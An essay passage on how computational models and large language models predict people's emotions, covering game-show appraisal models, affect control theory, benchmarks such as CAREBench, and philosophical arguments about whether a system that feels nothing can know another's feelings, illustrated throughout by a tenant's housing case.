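By this formula, winning $100 instead of $60 adds about 2.5 points. The last term makes shortfalls matter more than windfalls, because each dollar changes the result by 0.0915 points when the prize is below the wheel's average, compared with 0.0615 when it is above. The larger dataset also showed a small effect of near misses. Participants thought a man who only just missed the $100 sector would feel as though he had lost about another $2.

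The participants attributed loss aversion to the stick figure. If people forecast more loss aversion than they feel, as Kermer and colleagues found, a model that closely fits these ratings may be reproducing that error.

Ong and colleagues also used the model in reverse, to infer outcomes from emotions. Another 122 people saw the figure's emotions but not where the wheel had stopped, and judged how likely each prize was. Predictions calculated from the first group's ratings using Bayes' rule correlated at .806 with these judgements. The judgements from two halves of the group correlated with each other at .895, so the model could not have done much better.

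When the researchers added a facial expression, a model that combined it with the prize, weighting each by how informative it was, predicted people's judgements better (.812) than the face alone (.733) or the prize alone (.692). Words were harder to model. "Dang" suggested a happiness of 2.66 on its own, but after a win it raised the rating from 8.18 to 8.75. The model does not account for people saying the opposite of what they mean.

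Nobody in these gambles makes a choice or wrongs anyone, and the model predicts the same emotions for every player who gets the same result from the same wheel. It could predict that the tenant would be disappointed, but it can't take a broken promise into account.

### Split or Steal

In the British game show *Golden Balls*, two contestants talk in front of an audience, usually promising to share a pot of money. Then each secretly chooses "split" or "steal". If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, the stealer takes everything, and if both steal, they get nothing. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) built a three-module model that predicts how observers think a contestant will feel when the choices are revealed.

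The *inverse planning* module works out what a player wanted from what he chose. Stealing never pays less than splitting, so a player who cared only about money would always steal, yet contestants split about half the time. The module therefore gives each simulated player three desires of varying strength: to win money, to avoid getting more than the other player, and to avoid getting less. It computes the value of each choice as:

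U(choice) = Σ P(other's choice) × [w₁ × money − w₂ × advantage − w₃ × disadvantage],

summed over what the other player might do. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the strengths of the three desires. The model measures money against what the player expected to win and reduces the effect of very large sums. The more valuable choice is more likely, but players sometimes make the other one.

Because there is an audience, the program adds three more weights for how much the player cares what other people will think of his motives. To compute these, it has to work out what an onlooker would infer from each choice before the player makes it. The program then uses Bayes' rule to infer the player's motives and expectations from his choice. A player who split probably cared less about money, disliked taking advantage, and thought the other player would split too. Human observers drew very similar conclusions.

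The *computed appraisals* module compares the result with these desires and expectations, using four calculations.

- *Achieved utility* is how far the player got what he wanted.
- *Prediction error* is the gap between that and what he expected.
- *His own alternative* is what would have happened if he had chosen differently, which matters for regret and guilt.
- *The other player's alternative* is what would have happened if the other player had chosen differently, which matters for disappointment and relief.

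These are applied to money, fairness and reputation and, together with a measure of how unexpected the other player's choice was, produce 19 numbers. In the tenant's case, the other party is the office, and its alternative was to give her the nearby flat.

The *emotion concepts* module turns the 19 numbers into intensities for 20 emotions. Houlihan and colleagues derived the definitions from people's judgments, whereas OCC's were written by hand. They had 554 people rate how players would feel in various games, then fitted weights to the ratings, keeping as many weights as possible at zero. Gratitude, for example, was higher when the other player could have exploited someone and chose not to.

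The researchers tested the model on ratings from another 1,512 people. These observers saw 20 players, each with a photograph and a short description such as "Software engineer at Google". The model's predictions had a concordance of .854 with the observers' ratings. Concordance is like a correlation, but it is also lower when predictions are consistently too high or too low, and a score of 1 is perfect agreement. Concordance fell to .762 without inverse planning and to .663 without the social motives. One reason for the larger drop is that observers expected a player who split and took half to be about as happy as one who stole everything, which a model that considers only money cannot predict.

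Predicting differences between people was harder. The model's predictions of how each player would differ from a generic one correlated at .471 with the differences observers gave, compared with .107 without inverse planning and .146 without the social motives. The model did get some details right. Like the observers, it predicted more envy from the engineer than from a city councillor when each had split and lost everything to a player who stole.

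But the model's information about each player came from other observers, who had guessed his motives from his photograph, job and choice. Houlihan and colleagues describe this as drawing on stereotypes. A housing office that personalised its forecasts this way would rely on its staff's ideas about people like the tenant.

The bigger limitation is that all these scores measure agreement with onlookers. According to a report on the work by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the researchers emphasise that this is "not a model of how people actually feel". They created the 20 players from photographs and job descriptions, so there were no real feelings to check. They also acknowledge that observers make systematic errors. If observers overestimate how long a loser's misery will last, a model trained on their answers will score better by overestimating it too.

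Houlihan and colleagues cite work by Scherer and Ben Meuleman on the emotions people reported feeling in 6,000 real-life events. A classifier used people's ratings of 25 appraisals to choose among 14 emotions, and it picked the reported emotion for 51% of the events. Random guessing would get about 7%. Appraisals therefore contain information about what people feel, but people supplied the ratings here, and a program would have to work them out from the event.

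### Affect control theory

Affect control theory starts from the feelings that words carry in a whole culture. Survey participants rate words for people and acts on three scales: *evaluation* (bad to good), *potency* (weak to strong) and *activity* (slow to fast). In a survey of Indiana students from 2002–03, "manager" averaged 1.0, 1.6 and 1.3, on scales running from −4.3 to 4.3. The theory then predicts how an event changes these impressions. A mother who strikes her child seems less good than mothers in general. *Deflection* measures the total change:

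D = Σ (expected rating − resulting rating)²,

summed over the three scales for the actor, the act and the person acted on.

Suppose people expect an official to rate 1.0 for evaluation, 1.5 for potency and 0 for activity. After "the official deceives the tenant", he rates −1.0, 1.0 and 0 (these numbers are also invented). His part of the deflection is 2² + 0.5² + 0² = 4.25. If he had consulted her instead, the figure might be close to zero. High deflection means the event clashes with what people expect of those involved. In the theory, the tenant's own predicted emotion depends on how the event makes her look compared with the identity she normally has.

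In *The Use of Non-epistemic Values to Account for Bias*, Hoey, Chan and colleagues propose using deflection when a program ranks people, for example to shortlist job applicants. In the Indiana data, "manager hires student" has a deflection of 1.1, compared with 3.2 for "manager hires delinquent". "Man hires saleslady" scores 1.1, compared with 2.1 for "woman hires saleslady". Because participants gave the underlying ratings without knowing what the job was, Hoey and colleagues treat the differences as bias and try to remove them. They convert each deflection D into a probability proportional to e^(−αD), where α sets how strongly deflection counts, and divide the program's estimate of the applicant's success by that probability.

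In their toy example, a biased program gives applicants from a favoured group a 0.9 or 0.7 chance of success, depending on their degree, and gives similar applicants from another group 0.6 or 0.3. The correction changes these to 0.81 and 0.38 for the favoured group and 0.73 and 0.38 for the other. This brings the groups much closer, but the largest change is to the favoured group's less qualified applicants, whose chance falls by almost half.

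The example depends heavily on the researchers' choices. They assigned the labels by hand, calling one group "saleslady" and "student" and the other "criminal" and "delinquent" to represent a prejudiced committee's view. They used "fire" because the survey had no entry for "not hire", and chose α by looking at a graph. Hoey and colleagues call the work largely conceptual and want such programs only to inform the people making the decisions. They also warn that the people surveyed have to match the decision-makers, and that averages are misleading for identities people disagree about. A more basic objection is that people's reactions to a word like "criminal" may include information relevant to some jobs, which the method would remove along with the prejudice.

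Their method also measures how people feel about the applicant, not how the applicant will feel. A housing office could use it to check whether staff treat "pensioner" and "single mother" differently, but not to predict how the tenant's sister will feel.

### Where the methods break down

In most of these programs, someone has to choose the appraisals in advance. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) cites a meta-analysis that found 47 appraisals across theories. Choosing is easy for a game show, which has a pot of money, two choices and fixed rules. Houlihan and colleagues say most real social situations are much harder to reduce to such features.

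Even with the right variables, a program may lack information about what a particular person cares about. Past behaviour helps only if there is some to observe, and it is often ambiguous. For example, a tenant may have refused a flat across town because it was too far from her sister, or because it was on the fourth floor.

Ratings and rules learned from one population can also be wrong for another. If the tenant grew up somewhere officials never consult anyone, she may not take the letter as an insult. If her family expects her to look after her sister, she may feel guilt as well as loss. A program whose only family variable is distance won't predict the guilt.

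A single total also hides mixed emotions. The tenant may be relieved about the rent and miserable about her sister at the same time, but −0.4 gives only the balance. Houlihan's model handles this better because it computes a separate intensity for each of 20 emotions, so it can predict that a player who steals the pot will feel both excited and guilty. But it covers only reactions to a known result, so it omits the hope and fear that the tenant probably feels during her weeks of waiting for the letter.

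### Adding language models

Language models help with the first of these problems because they can read an ordinary description of an event. Yongsatianchot, Theill-Madsen and Marsella (2023), in *What's Next in Affective Modeling?*, note that in Bayesian models someone must first translate the event into probabilities. They gave GPT-4 short written scenes about a sports fan named Robert and asked, for example, which team he supported if he was angry at the goalkeeper. GPT-4 answered all 22 football questions correctly. It made mistakes on eight of 30 questions about quidditch, the fictional sport from *Harry Potter*, but corrected them all after the researchers had it recall how many points a catch was worth. The researchers still expected language models to supplement models of how emotions arise, not replace them entirely.

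For the housing office, a language model could read the tenant's letters and list her concerns, and a structured model could do the arithmetic. The tenant could then inspect the result and correct it, for example if the program had wrongly assigned her sister a value of 0.2. This is harder when a language model produces only a finished forecast.

More recent work examines how well language models handle the appraisals themselves. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* trains them to predict a spread of appraisals instead of a single value, since people often appraise the same situation differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) uses *linear probes*, simple formulas trained to estimate a quantity from a model's internal numbers. In the later stages of processing, the probes could detect how pleasant an event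 was and whether somebody else had caused it. Language models can therefore contain something like appraisals that nobody programmed in, though detecting them does not by itself prove that the model uses them.

*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) found that all the models it tested, including OpenAI's o3, linked emotions to whether events helped or hindered a person's goals. The models were much less reliable about who was accountable. Llama 3's accountability ratings, for instance, did not differ significantly from one emotion to another. *CAREBench* (2026) tests each step separately, from the story to the appraisals to the emotion. Accountability matters a great deal in the tenant's case, because a model that identified her loss but not the office's responsibility would predict sadness when she is furious.

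## How accurately do language models predict what people feel?

A language model's measured accuracy depends on what researchers compare its predictions with. Suppose twenty people read the tenant's file, and fourteen of them say she will be disappointed. A researcher who counts the model as correct if it also answers "disappointed" is measuring *agreement with observers*. If the researcher instead asks the tenant, and she says she is furious, then the model and the fourteen readers all count as wrong.

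Agreement with observers is easier to measure, because the researcher can invent the people in the stories. A model can also easily beat human readers on this measure. In this example, the readers match the majority answer 70% of the time on average. A model that always gives the most popular answer scores 100%, even though that answer is wrong about what the tenant feels.

Self-reports can be wrong too, but the office needs to know what the tenant feels, and other people's guesses help only when they are right. (Questionnaires that give models an empathy score, and ratings of how sympathetic their replies sound, measure something else again.)

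### Agreement with onlookers

Language models got their best early results in tests that compared their answers with those of observers. For *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) wrote questions based on 20 short background stories. In one story, a student called Amy applies to two colleges. The researchers varied which college she wanted, whether she thought she could influence the decision and which college accepted her, then asked what she felt. Other questions gave her emotion and asked what explained it, such as which college she had wanted if she was joyful about getting into the state college. Half of the 1,280 questions included a picture of the character's face. Each question received about 20 answers from a pool of 567 people.

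The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the stories about goals and control, individual people chose the majority's emotion from four options 64% of the time and Claude did so 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Claude was better than individual people at judging how much control a character felt she had (87% against 73%), but worse at judging whether a character felt safe (61% against 70%). Asking the models to reason step by step raised their agreement with the majority by about 7 percentage points on average.

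Gandhi and colleagues also used appraisal theory to derive an expected emotion for each story. For instance, a character who saw a bad outcome coming was expected to feel resigned. In the stories about safety and surprise, these expectations matched the majority's answer only 41% of the time, while individual people matched it 69% of the time. The models had therefore learned something about how people ordinarily judge emotions that a simple table of rules from the theory would have missed.

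But Amy is fictional, like the players in Houlihan's game-show model, so there were no real feelings to check anyone's answers against. A harder test has since compared the predictions of later GPT and Claude models with people's descriptions of their own feelings.

### When experts prefer the wrong answer

A prediction can convince every observer and still be false. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) show how often this might happen. They collected 33,679 Reddit posts in which people named their own emotion, then hid the emotion word and had 14 models guess it. In one post, the hidden word is "afraid". The writer has just won a part in a film, so the obvious guess is "excited", but the writer explains that the director doesn't know he has hired somebody with no acting skills.

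GPT-4o, the best of the larger models, guessed the exact word 31% of the time. Exact matches were hard because the posts contained 251 different emotion words. The researchers therefore also broke each word down into eight basic emotions and two general tones, positive and negative, so that "angry" and "furious" would count as the same. GPT-4o scored 39% on this measure. Showing it four similar posts with their answers raised its scores to 36% for exact words and 44% for the broader categories.

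Step-by-step reasoning had helped models agree with observers in the stories about Amy, but here it made little difference to GPT-4o and lowered the scores of most other models. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that reasoning helps models match observers' judgments and makes them worse at matching self-reports, but they do show that a gain on one standard may not carry over to the other.

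Being good at filling in missing words also helps a model on this test. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model trained to do this, got 32% of the words exactly right, slightly more than GPT-4o did when given no examples. But some of the larger models' errors were systematic. They overused words such as "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "grateful", and often chose milder words than the writers had, such as "angry" for "furious" or "afraid" for "terrified". A housing office that used such a model to decide which tenants to ring first would tend to underestimate how angry the angriest ones were.

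Shu and colleagues then took 213 posts on which GPT-4o's guess differed from the writer's word in its basic emotions or tone. They asked three emotion experts which word fitted better, without revealing which was which. By majority vote, the experts preferred the model's word in 97 posts, nearly half of these errors, and the writer's in 89. They judged both words equally good in 5 posts and reached no majority in the other 22.

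The experts agreed unanimously on only 36% of the posts, so their slight preference for the model is weak evidence. Some writers may have chosen their words carelessly, but when a tenant writes to the office "I feel humiliated," three experts cannot overrule that just because they find "disappointed" more plausible.

### Strangers, models and the writer's own label

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users in the United States to upload some of their recent posts and tick every emotion they thought each one expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six strangers labelled each of the 729 posts from the same list. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the writer in at least two of these. Five models did the same task: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash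 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers scored each group with *F1*, which combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of a guesser's labels that the writer also chose, and *recall* is the share of the writer's labels that the guesser found. If the tenant ticks "angry" and "sad" and a reader ticks only "angry", the reader's precision is 1, his recall is 0.5, and his F1 is 0.67. A perfect F1 score is 1.

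Averaged over the emotions, the models' combined answer scored 0.40, compared with 0.32 for strangers who resembled the writer and 0.28 for strangers who did not. The models' advantage came from recall. They found 0.50 of the emotions the writers had ticked, while the two groups of strangers found 0.29 and 0.24. The models' precision was no better than that of the similar strangers, so any label they chose was just as likely to be wrong. For grief, sadness and curiosity, the similar strangers did as well as the models or better.

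Part of the human deficit probably comes from how Li and colleagues combined the answers. An emotion counted for a group of three strangers only if at least two of them chose it, so if one ticked "joy", another "excitement" and the third "pride", the group had no answer. This may help explain why, on at least half the posts, the dissimilar strangers' combined answer included none of the writer's labels. When scored individually, similar strangers got 0.30 and dissimilar strangers got 0.28, so sharing the writer's age group, gender and race helped very little. Telling the models about these characteristics also made almost no practical difference.

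The posts everyone did badly on often showed little emotion. One writer used a smiley face when introducing a pet dove called Toki, and ticked love, excitement and optimism. Other writers ticked "neutral" for posts full of emotional language. Li and colleagues could not check whether those writers felt nothing or ticked carelessly, and kept the labels.

The writers were also reporting what each post expressed, up to a year after writing it, which is not quite the same as what they felt at the time. A tenant who answers the office's letter with "Thank you for letting me know" might say that her reply expresses gratitude, without describing how she felt when she read the letter.

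### A thousand stories, step by step

*CAREBench* comes closer to measuring what a person felt. It contains 1,000 stories of recent emotional events from people in Britain and the United States. After telling the story, each narrator explained in their own words why the event mattered to them, how certain the situation was, whether the event helped or hindered what they wanted, how much control they had, and who was responsible. They then rated the event on 22 appraisals, selected the emotions they had felt, and rated how strong the positive and negative ones were. For 500 of the stories, five observers read only the story and tried to guess the narrator's answers.

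The benchmark tests six models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are large commercial models. Qwen 3.5-9B and Llama 3.1-8B are small general-purpose ones. PsyLLM has had extra training on counselling conversations, and EmoLLaMa on emotional text.

At the first step, evaluators compared observers' and models' explanations with the narrator's own. They judged 57% of Claude's explanations consistent with the narrator's, compared with 45% of the observers', but picked Claude's and the observers' as the best explanation about equally often (15% each). Observers tended to write short answers based on their own experience, while the models wrote longer ones, and a long answer that covers several possibilities is more likely to include the right one.

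The results for the remaining steps are below. Lower is better for errors, and higher is better for matches.

| | Observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the 22 appraisals | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Error on strength of negative feeling | 0.324 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| Error on strength of positive feeling | 0.259 | 0.213 | 0.210 |
| Match on negative emotions (F1 per story) | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
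| Match on positive emotions (F1 per story) | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |

On most measures, both large models guessed the narrators' answers better than a typical stranger did. But the observers' column shows the average of their individual scores. Averaging the five observers' ratings before scoring them would cancel out some of their errors and probably shrink the models' lead. GPT-4o also wrote each story from the narrator's replies to a chatbot, and although narrators could correct the text, its style may suit other language models.

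The models did worst with positive emotions, often failing to identify that a narrator had felt hopeful, grateful or inspired. Whether Claude or the observers score higher depends on how the scores are averaged. Claude scores slightly higher (0.535 against 0.525) when every emotion label counts equally, instead of every story.

The models had the most trouble with appraisals of accountability, control and certainty, and did better at judging whether an event mattered to the narrator. According to developmental research that *CAREBench* cites, children also learn to judge whether something matters to a person before they can work out control and blame.

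Models that did well at one step did not always do well at the next. PsyLLM had the lowest error on the appraisals (0.349) but was worse than Claude and GPT-5.2 at naming emotions. EmoLLaMa's explanations shared the most wording with the narrators', but its choices of emotion were among the worst.

Another test helps show whether models use appraisals at all. The researchers found stories where a narrator and an observer had rated the event on opposite sides of the scale, for instance where the narrator blamed somebody and the observer didn't. They gave each model the story twice, once with the narrator's explanation and once with the observer's. The appraisal ratings from Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen mostly differed in the same direction as the people's. EmoLLaMa's ratings hardly changed. Llama and PsyLLM responded more weakly than the leading three, although they were reasonably good at naming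 negative emotions. They may have named them by associating kinds of event with kinds of emotion, a method that fails when somebody reacts unusually.

### Telling people apart

A model can be right about how most people feel without being able to tell one person from another. If 70% of tenants would hate to move away from their relatives, a model that predicts this for every tenant will be right 70% of the time, but it will never identify a tenant who wants to move away.

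The five observers in *CAREBench* often read the same story differently. Researchers ran each of the four open models repeatedly and found little match between where its answers varied and where the observers' did. For Qwen, the best of the four, the rank correlation between how much the observers disagreed about an appraisal and how much the model's answers varied on it was 0.20. Giving Qwen a profile of each observer, with age, background and personality scores, raised the correlation only to 0.22. For Llama, profiles lowered it from 0.09 to −0.06. Giving the models each observer's reasoning about the story raised the correlations to 0.27 for Qwen and 0.13 for Llama, which are still low.

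The researchers did not run this test on the larger models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which might do better. The test also covers differences between observers but not between narrators. A model that can predict that two neighbours will disagree about the tenant's move could still fail to predict how the tenant herself differs from other tenants.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar weakness when models stood in for particular people. A *digital twin* here is a language model that receives a person's earlier survey answers and then answers new questions as that person. In 17 decision-making tasks, twins built on several models had average accuracies of 68% to 72%. But when the researchers checked, question by question, whether people who gave higher answers had twins who also did, most of the correlations were below 0.30. In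 about half the tasks, the correlations were no better than a random baseline would often produce. The study used models up to DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. It tested decisions, social judgements and personality, not feelings, so it is better evidence that average accuracy can mislead than it is about how well models predict emotion.

### Satisfaction with a whole life

A model that predicts reactions to single events well may still not predict well how satisfied people are with their lives. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used the World Values Survey, which asks people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole. They took 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries and turned each person's other answers into a short profile, including age, income, health, job, country and how free the person felt. GPT-4o mini,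 Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B then predicted each person's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

The models' predictions were off by an average of 1.57 points (GPT and Llama) to 1.80 points (Gemma). An ordinary linear regression, which multiplies each answer by a fixed weight and adds up the results, was off by 1.37. The 0.43-point gap between the regression and the worst model is about as large as the effect of becoming unemployed or getting married, which the researchers put at around 0.4 points.

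The comparison favored the regression, because the researchers fitted its weights to 80% of the survey and tested it on the rest, while the language models received no such training. The result therefore doesn't show that regressions are inherently better at modeling how people feel, but it is a good reason for an office with a few thousand satisfaction surveys to try an ordinary regression before paying for a language model.

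The language models made their largest errors with people who rated their lives 4 or lower. The regression had the same problem to a lesser degree. Any method designed to keep its average error low will tend to predict values near the middle, because most people are near the middle. These errors are a problem for public services, since the least satisfied people are often the ones a service most needs to find.

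Pataranutaporn and colleagues also compared what the models' predictions and people's real answers depended on. All four models gave too little weight to income and to how much freedom people felt they had. They overestimated the harm done by unemployment and poor health, and all except Claude overestimated the benefit of education. The error about freedom matters for the tenant, because the office never gave her the say it had promised. A model that underrates freedom may well underrate her wish to be consulted. The survey can't show how much consulting her would help, though, because satisfied people may feel freer regardless of the choices they have.

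The models understated the differences between countries too. After allowing for income, health and similar factors, average satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models placed most countries within half a point of the United States. Although every profile stated the country, the models missed the unusually high satisfaction reported in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and most of the shortfall in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. Three of the four models also had larger unexplained errors in countries that were poorer and had less internet access, which suggests that they were trained on too little text from those countries.

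To test whether telling a model about such differences improves its predictions, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the general finding that life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is typically lower than in most other regions. This corrected part of the model's error for Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya, but it also changed the predictions for Latin America, which the added text had not mentioned.

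In another experiment, the researchers gave the models invented research papers claiming, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices every day are more satisfied with life and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They asked the models to predict satisfaction for activities that fell in between, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or befriending creatures that speak in riddles. The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama fell gradually as the wording moved from unicorns towards dinosaurs, while Claude's changed much less. When the papers reversed the two claims, the trend reversed.

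Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models rely on similarity of wording instead of understanding. This could explain the survey errors, since people often talk about education as though it made for a good life. But a person who believed the papers might also expect messages from mythical beings to have much the same effect as unicorn voices. The experiment shows that models extend a claim to similar cases, without showing that this caused their mistakes about real people. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025.

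### How models turn outcomes into feelings

To predict how the tenant will feel about saving £80 a month, a model has to convert an amount of money into a strength of feeling. Marks and Vollberg studied how ten models make this conversion by asking each one to rate its own feelings as a participant in an experiment. They did not ask the models to predict a user's feelings, so the results are only evidence about a tendency that might affect such predictions.

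The models rated wins and losses of between 20p and £12 on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Marks and Vollberg then fitted a curve to the size of the ratings:

rating = β × amount^ρ.

Here β is the strength of the feeling about £1, and ρ describes how quickly the feeling grows with the amount. If ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the feeling. If ρ is close to 0, the model gives almost the same rating whatever the amount.

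When each outcome came in a separate prompt, every model's ratings rose far less than in proportion to the amount of money. For GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, the exponent relating amount to rating (ρ) was around 0.16 to 0.20, so they rated winning £12 as only about twice as good as winning 20p, though it is 60 times as much. A standard estimate of ρ for people, based on their choices, is about 0.88, which would make the larger win about 37 times as good.

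Most of the models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people doing the same task rated the two about equally strongly. Gemini 3 Flash rated large wins close to the maximum of +50 but equally large losses at only about −25. Marks and Vollberg suspect that this bias comes partly from written language, where positive emotion words are more common than negative ones. A version of Llama not yet trained to answer users showed the same bias, although that result came from an earlier run with slightly different wording.

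When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the outcomes together, their ratings became almost proportional to the money, with ρ between 0.87 and 0.98, and the bias towards gains disappeared or reversed slightly. When the models rated outcomes one by one but could see their earlier ratings, the curve fell in between. The curve straightened in much the same way in a second task using share prices. The models seem to base their ratings on whatever comparisons are available rather than on a fixed internal scale.

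This may be why the isolated ratings predicted the models' choices poorly, since choosing between a gamble and a sure sum always involves a comparison. The models' choices mostly followed expected value, with little or no extra weight on losses. People who dislike losing money could not assume that one of these models would weigh losses as they do when giving them financial advice.

If models forecast other people's feelings in the same way, the office could get different answers depending on whether it asked about the two flats separately or side by side. The forecasts might also put too much emphasis on the pleasure of a lower rent and too little on the pain of losing the sister's company. The office can test whether the wording matters by asking both ways and checking whether the ranking of the flats changes.

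Models also seem to represent each emotion more narrowly than people do. In the revised version of *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), researchers at Pennsylvania State University gave 270 everyday situations covering 15 emotions to 72 people and eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each situation named the emotion, as in "Imagine that you recently... and you felt angry". The people and models answered questions on 17 appraisals, such as how pleasant the situation was or how much effort it took.

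People's appraisals varied more from one angry situation to another than the models' did, while the models' appraisals differed more between emotions. Models from different companies were also more alike than separate groups of people were. Asking a model to answer as someone of a particular age or background did not remove the difference. Some of the variation in people's answers is presumably noise, but people who differed in how they appraised one half of the situations tended to differ in the same way on the other half.

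*Too Categorical to be Human* suggests how predictions may go wrong in an unusual case, though it does not measure whether anyone predicts another person's feelings correctly. The tenant might be furious about the broken promise and still feel that she could easily have changed the outcome by ringing the office sooner. A model with a narrow idea of anger may instead describe a typical furious person, who feels powerless and blames only the other side.

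### What asking adds

Human strangers did worse than the models at labelling posts and at most of the steps with real stories, which makes the models' scores look less poor. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the strangers' results, since telling people to take another person's perspective did not help in experiments by Eyal and her colleagues.

For language models, *CAREBench* comes close to a comparison between imagining a person's perspective and asking for it. Researchers told both observers and models to imagine themselves in the narrator's position. In one further test, they gave each model the narrator's own explanation of the event along with the story. In another, they had the model write its own explanation first.

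All six models predicted the appraisals better when given the narrator's explanation. GPT-5.2's error fell by 0.022 and Claude's by 0.019. When these two models instead used explanations they had written themselves from the narrator's imagined point of view, their errors rose by 0.011 and 0.017 respectively, and GPT-5.2's match on negative emotions dropped by 0.10. The models' own explanations tended to exaggerate the emotion, which seems to have made their predictions less accurate.

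The gains were modest, and the narrator's explanation did little to help the models choose the right emotions for each story. The narrator's appraisal ratings helped more, improving the models' estimates of how strong the feelings were. This is partly unsurprising, since the same person supplied the hints and the answers. But the office would be in the same position if it asked the tenant what the move meant to her before predicting how she would feel.

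The accuracy of a prediction also depends on what the person has been asked. Zhang and Ma found that digital twins were better at predicting a person's answers to a personality questionnaire when they had that person's earlier answers to closely related psychological questions. Those answers alone worked nearly as well as all the data the researchers had, while demographic facts such as age and sex were much less useful. The housing office's file probably contains the tenant's date of birth, income and household size, but a conversation about what she would miss if she moved would be more useful to a model.

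All the posts and stories in these tests came from people who already knew what had happened to them. The office has to predict the tenant's reaction before she has moved, when she may also be wrong about it. The office could test a model by recording the model's forecast and the tenant's on the day of the decision, then asking her a month later how she feels. If her forecast was closer, the office would have done better to ask her than to use the model.

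## Can a system that feels nothing know what another person feels?

Suppose a language model forecasts that the tenant will be furious, and a month later she says that she was. The model would score full marks in an accuracy test. Many people would still deny that it knew what she felt, because it has never been furious itself. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. To know what another person feels, one has to know what it is like for her.
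2. Nobody can know what a feeling is like without having had it, or something close to it.
3. The system has never felt anything.
4. Therefore the system cannot know what another person feels.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The premise that the system has never felt anything is an assumption, because whether any machine is conscious remains an open question. The argument doesn't apply to a machine that does feel. Philosophers have argued most about the premise that only experience can teach what a feeling is like.

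### Nagel's bat and Jackson's Mary

In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a zoologist could learn exactly how bats find their way by making high-pitched cries and sensing the echoes, and still have no idea what this is like for the bat. Imagining herself hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in her mouth wouldn't help, because she would only be imagining what a bat's life would be like for a human. The housing officer who imagined himself in the tenant's place made the same mistake. He could reduce it by learning more about the tenant, but Nagel doubted that learning more about bats would help the zoologist in the same way.

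Nagel did not think that people are closed to one another. He held that one person can know what another's experience is like if they are similar enough for one to take up the other's point of view. He doubted, though, that he could know the inner life of someone deaf and blind from birth. A system that feels nothing would presumably be worse placed than the zoologist, since it would have no experience of its own to start from. Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, argues that ChatGPT has no substantial point of view at all, because it lacks beliefs, values and interests. (Currie's main question is whether people can empathise with a chatbot, rather than the reverse.)

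Frank Jackson, another philosopher, invented Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour, eyes and brains from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, Jackson argued, she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already had all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical, though he later gave up this conclusion. In "What Mary Didn't Know" (1986), he added that Mary also learns something about other people, because she realises how little she had understood of what they were seeing.

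A language model is in some ways like Mary. Its training text contains more descriptions of anger than anyone could read in a lifetime, but if it feels nothing, it has never experienced what they describe. Mary could still tell from inside her room, using a scan of a man's brain, that he was seeing red and not green, and she knew that people find red closer to orange than to blue. When Jackson introduced Mary in 1982, he thought that the felt qualities of experience have no effect on the physical world, including on what people say and do. If so, not knowing those qualities would never affect Mary's predictions, and a machine with no grasp of them could still predict every word of the tenant's complaint.

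L. A. Paul applied this line of thought to decisions in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they want. Her examples include having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. Beforehand, a person can't imagine what the outcome will be like for her, so she has no value to put into the expected-utility formula. A tenant who has lived beside her sister since childhood may face a mild version of this problem when she tries to imagine living across town.

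The tenant could ask people who have made similar moves. But Paul thinks that someone who settled a major choice in her own life purely on other people's reports would be giving up her own perspective on it. That gives the tenant a reason to hesitate, but the office can use such reports freely because it was never choosing from her perspective. Paul also accepts that people can rule out some outcomes, such as being eaten by a shark, without trying them. And if the tenant herself does not yet know what the move will be like, a machine that lacks this knowledge too is at no disadvantage to her.

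### A fact or an ability

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow agreed that Mary gains something when she sees the tomato, but denied that what she gains is a fact. Nemirow proposed that knowing what an experience is like is knowing how to imagine it. In "What Experience Teaches" (1988), Lewis added the abilities to remember the experience and to recognise it when it comes again. Similarly, someone who has read every book about cycling and then learns to ride gains an ability without discovering a fact that the books left out.

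Critics such as Michael Tye reply that someone can know what an experience is like without having these abilities. A person looking at an exact shade of red knows what it is like to see it, but a minute later she may be unable to picture that shade or tell it from similar ones. Lewis's defenders could answer that she had the abilities only while she was looking, but it's odd to say she could imagine the shade only while she was seeing it and had no need to imagine it.

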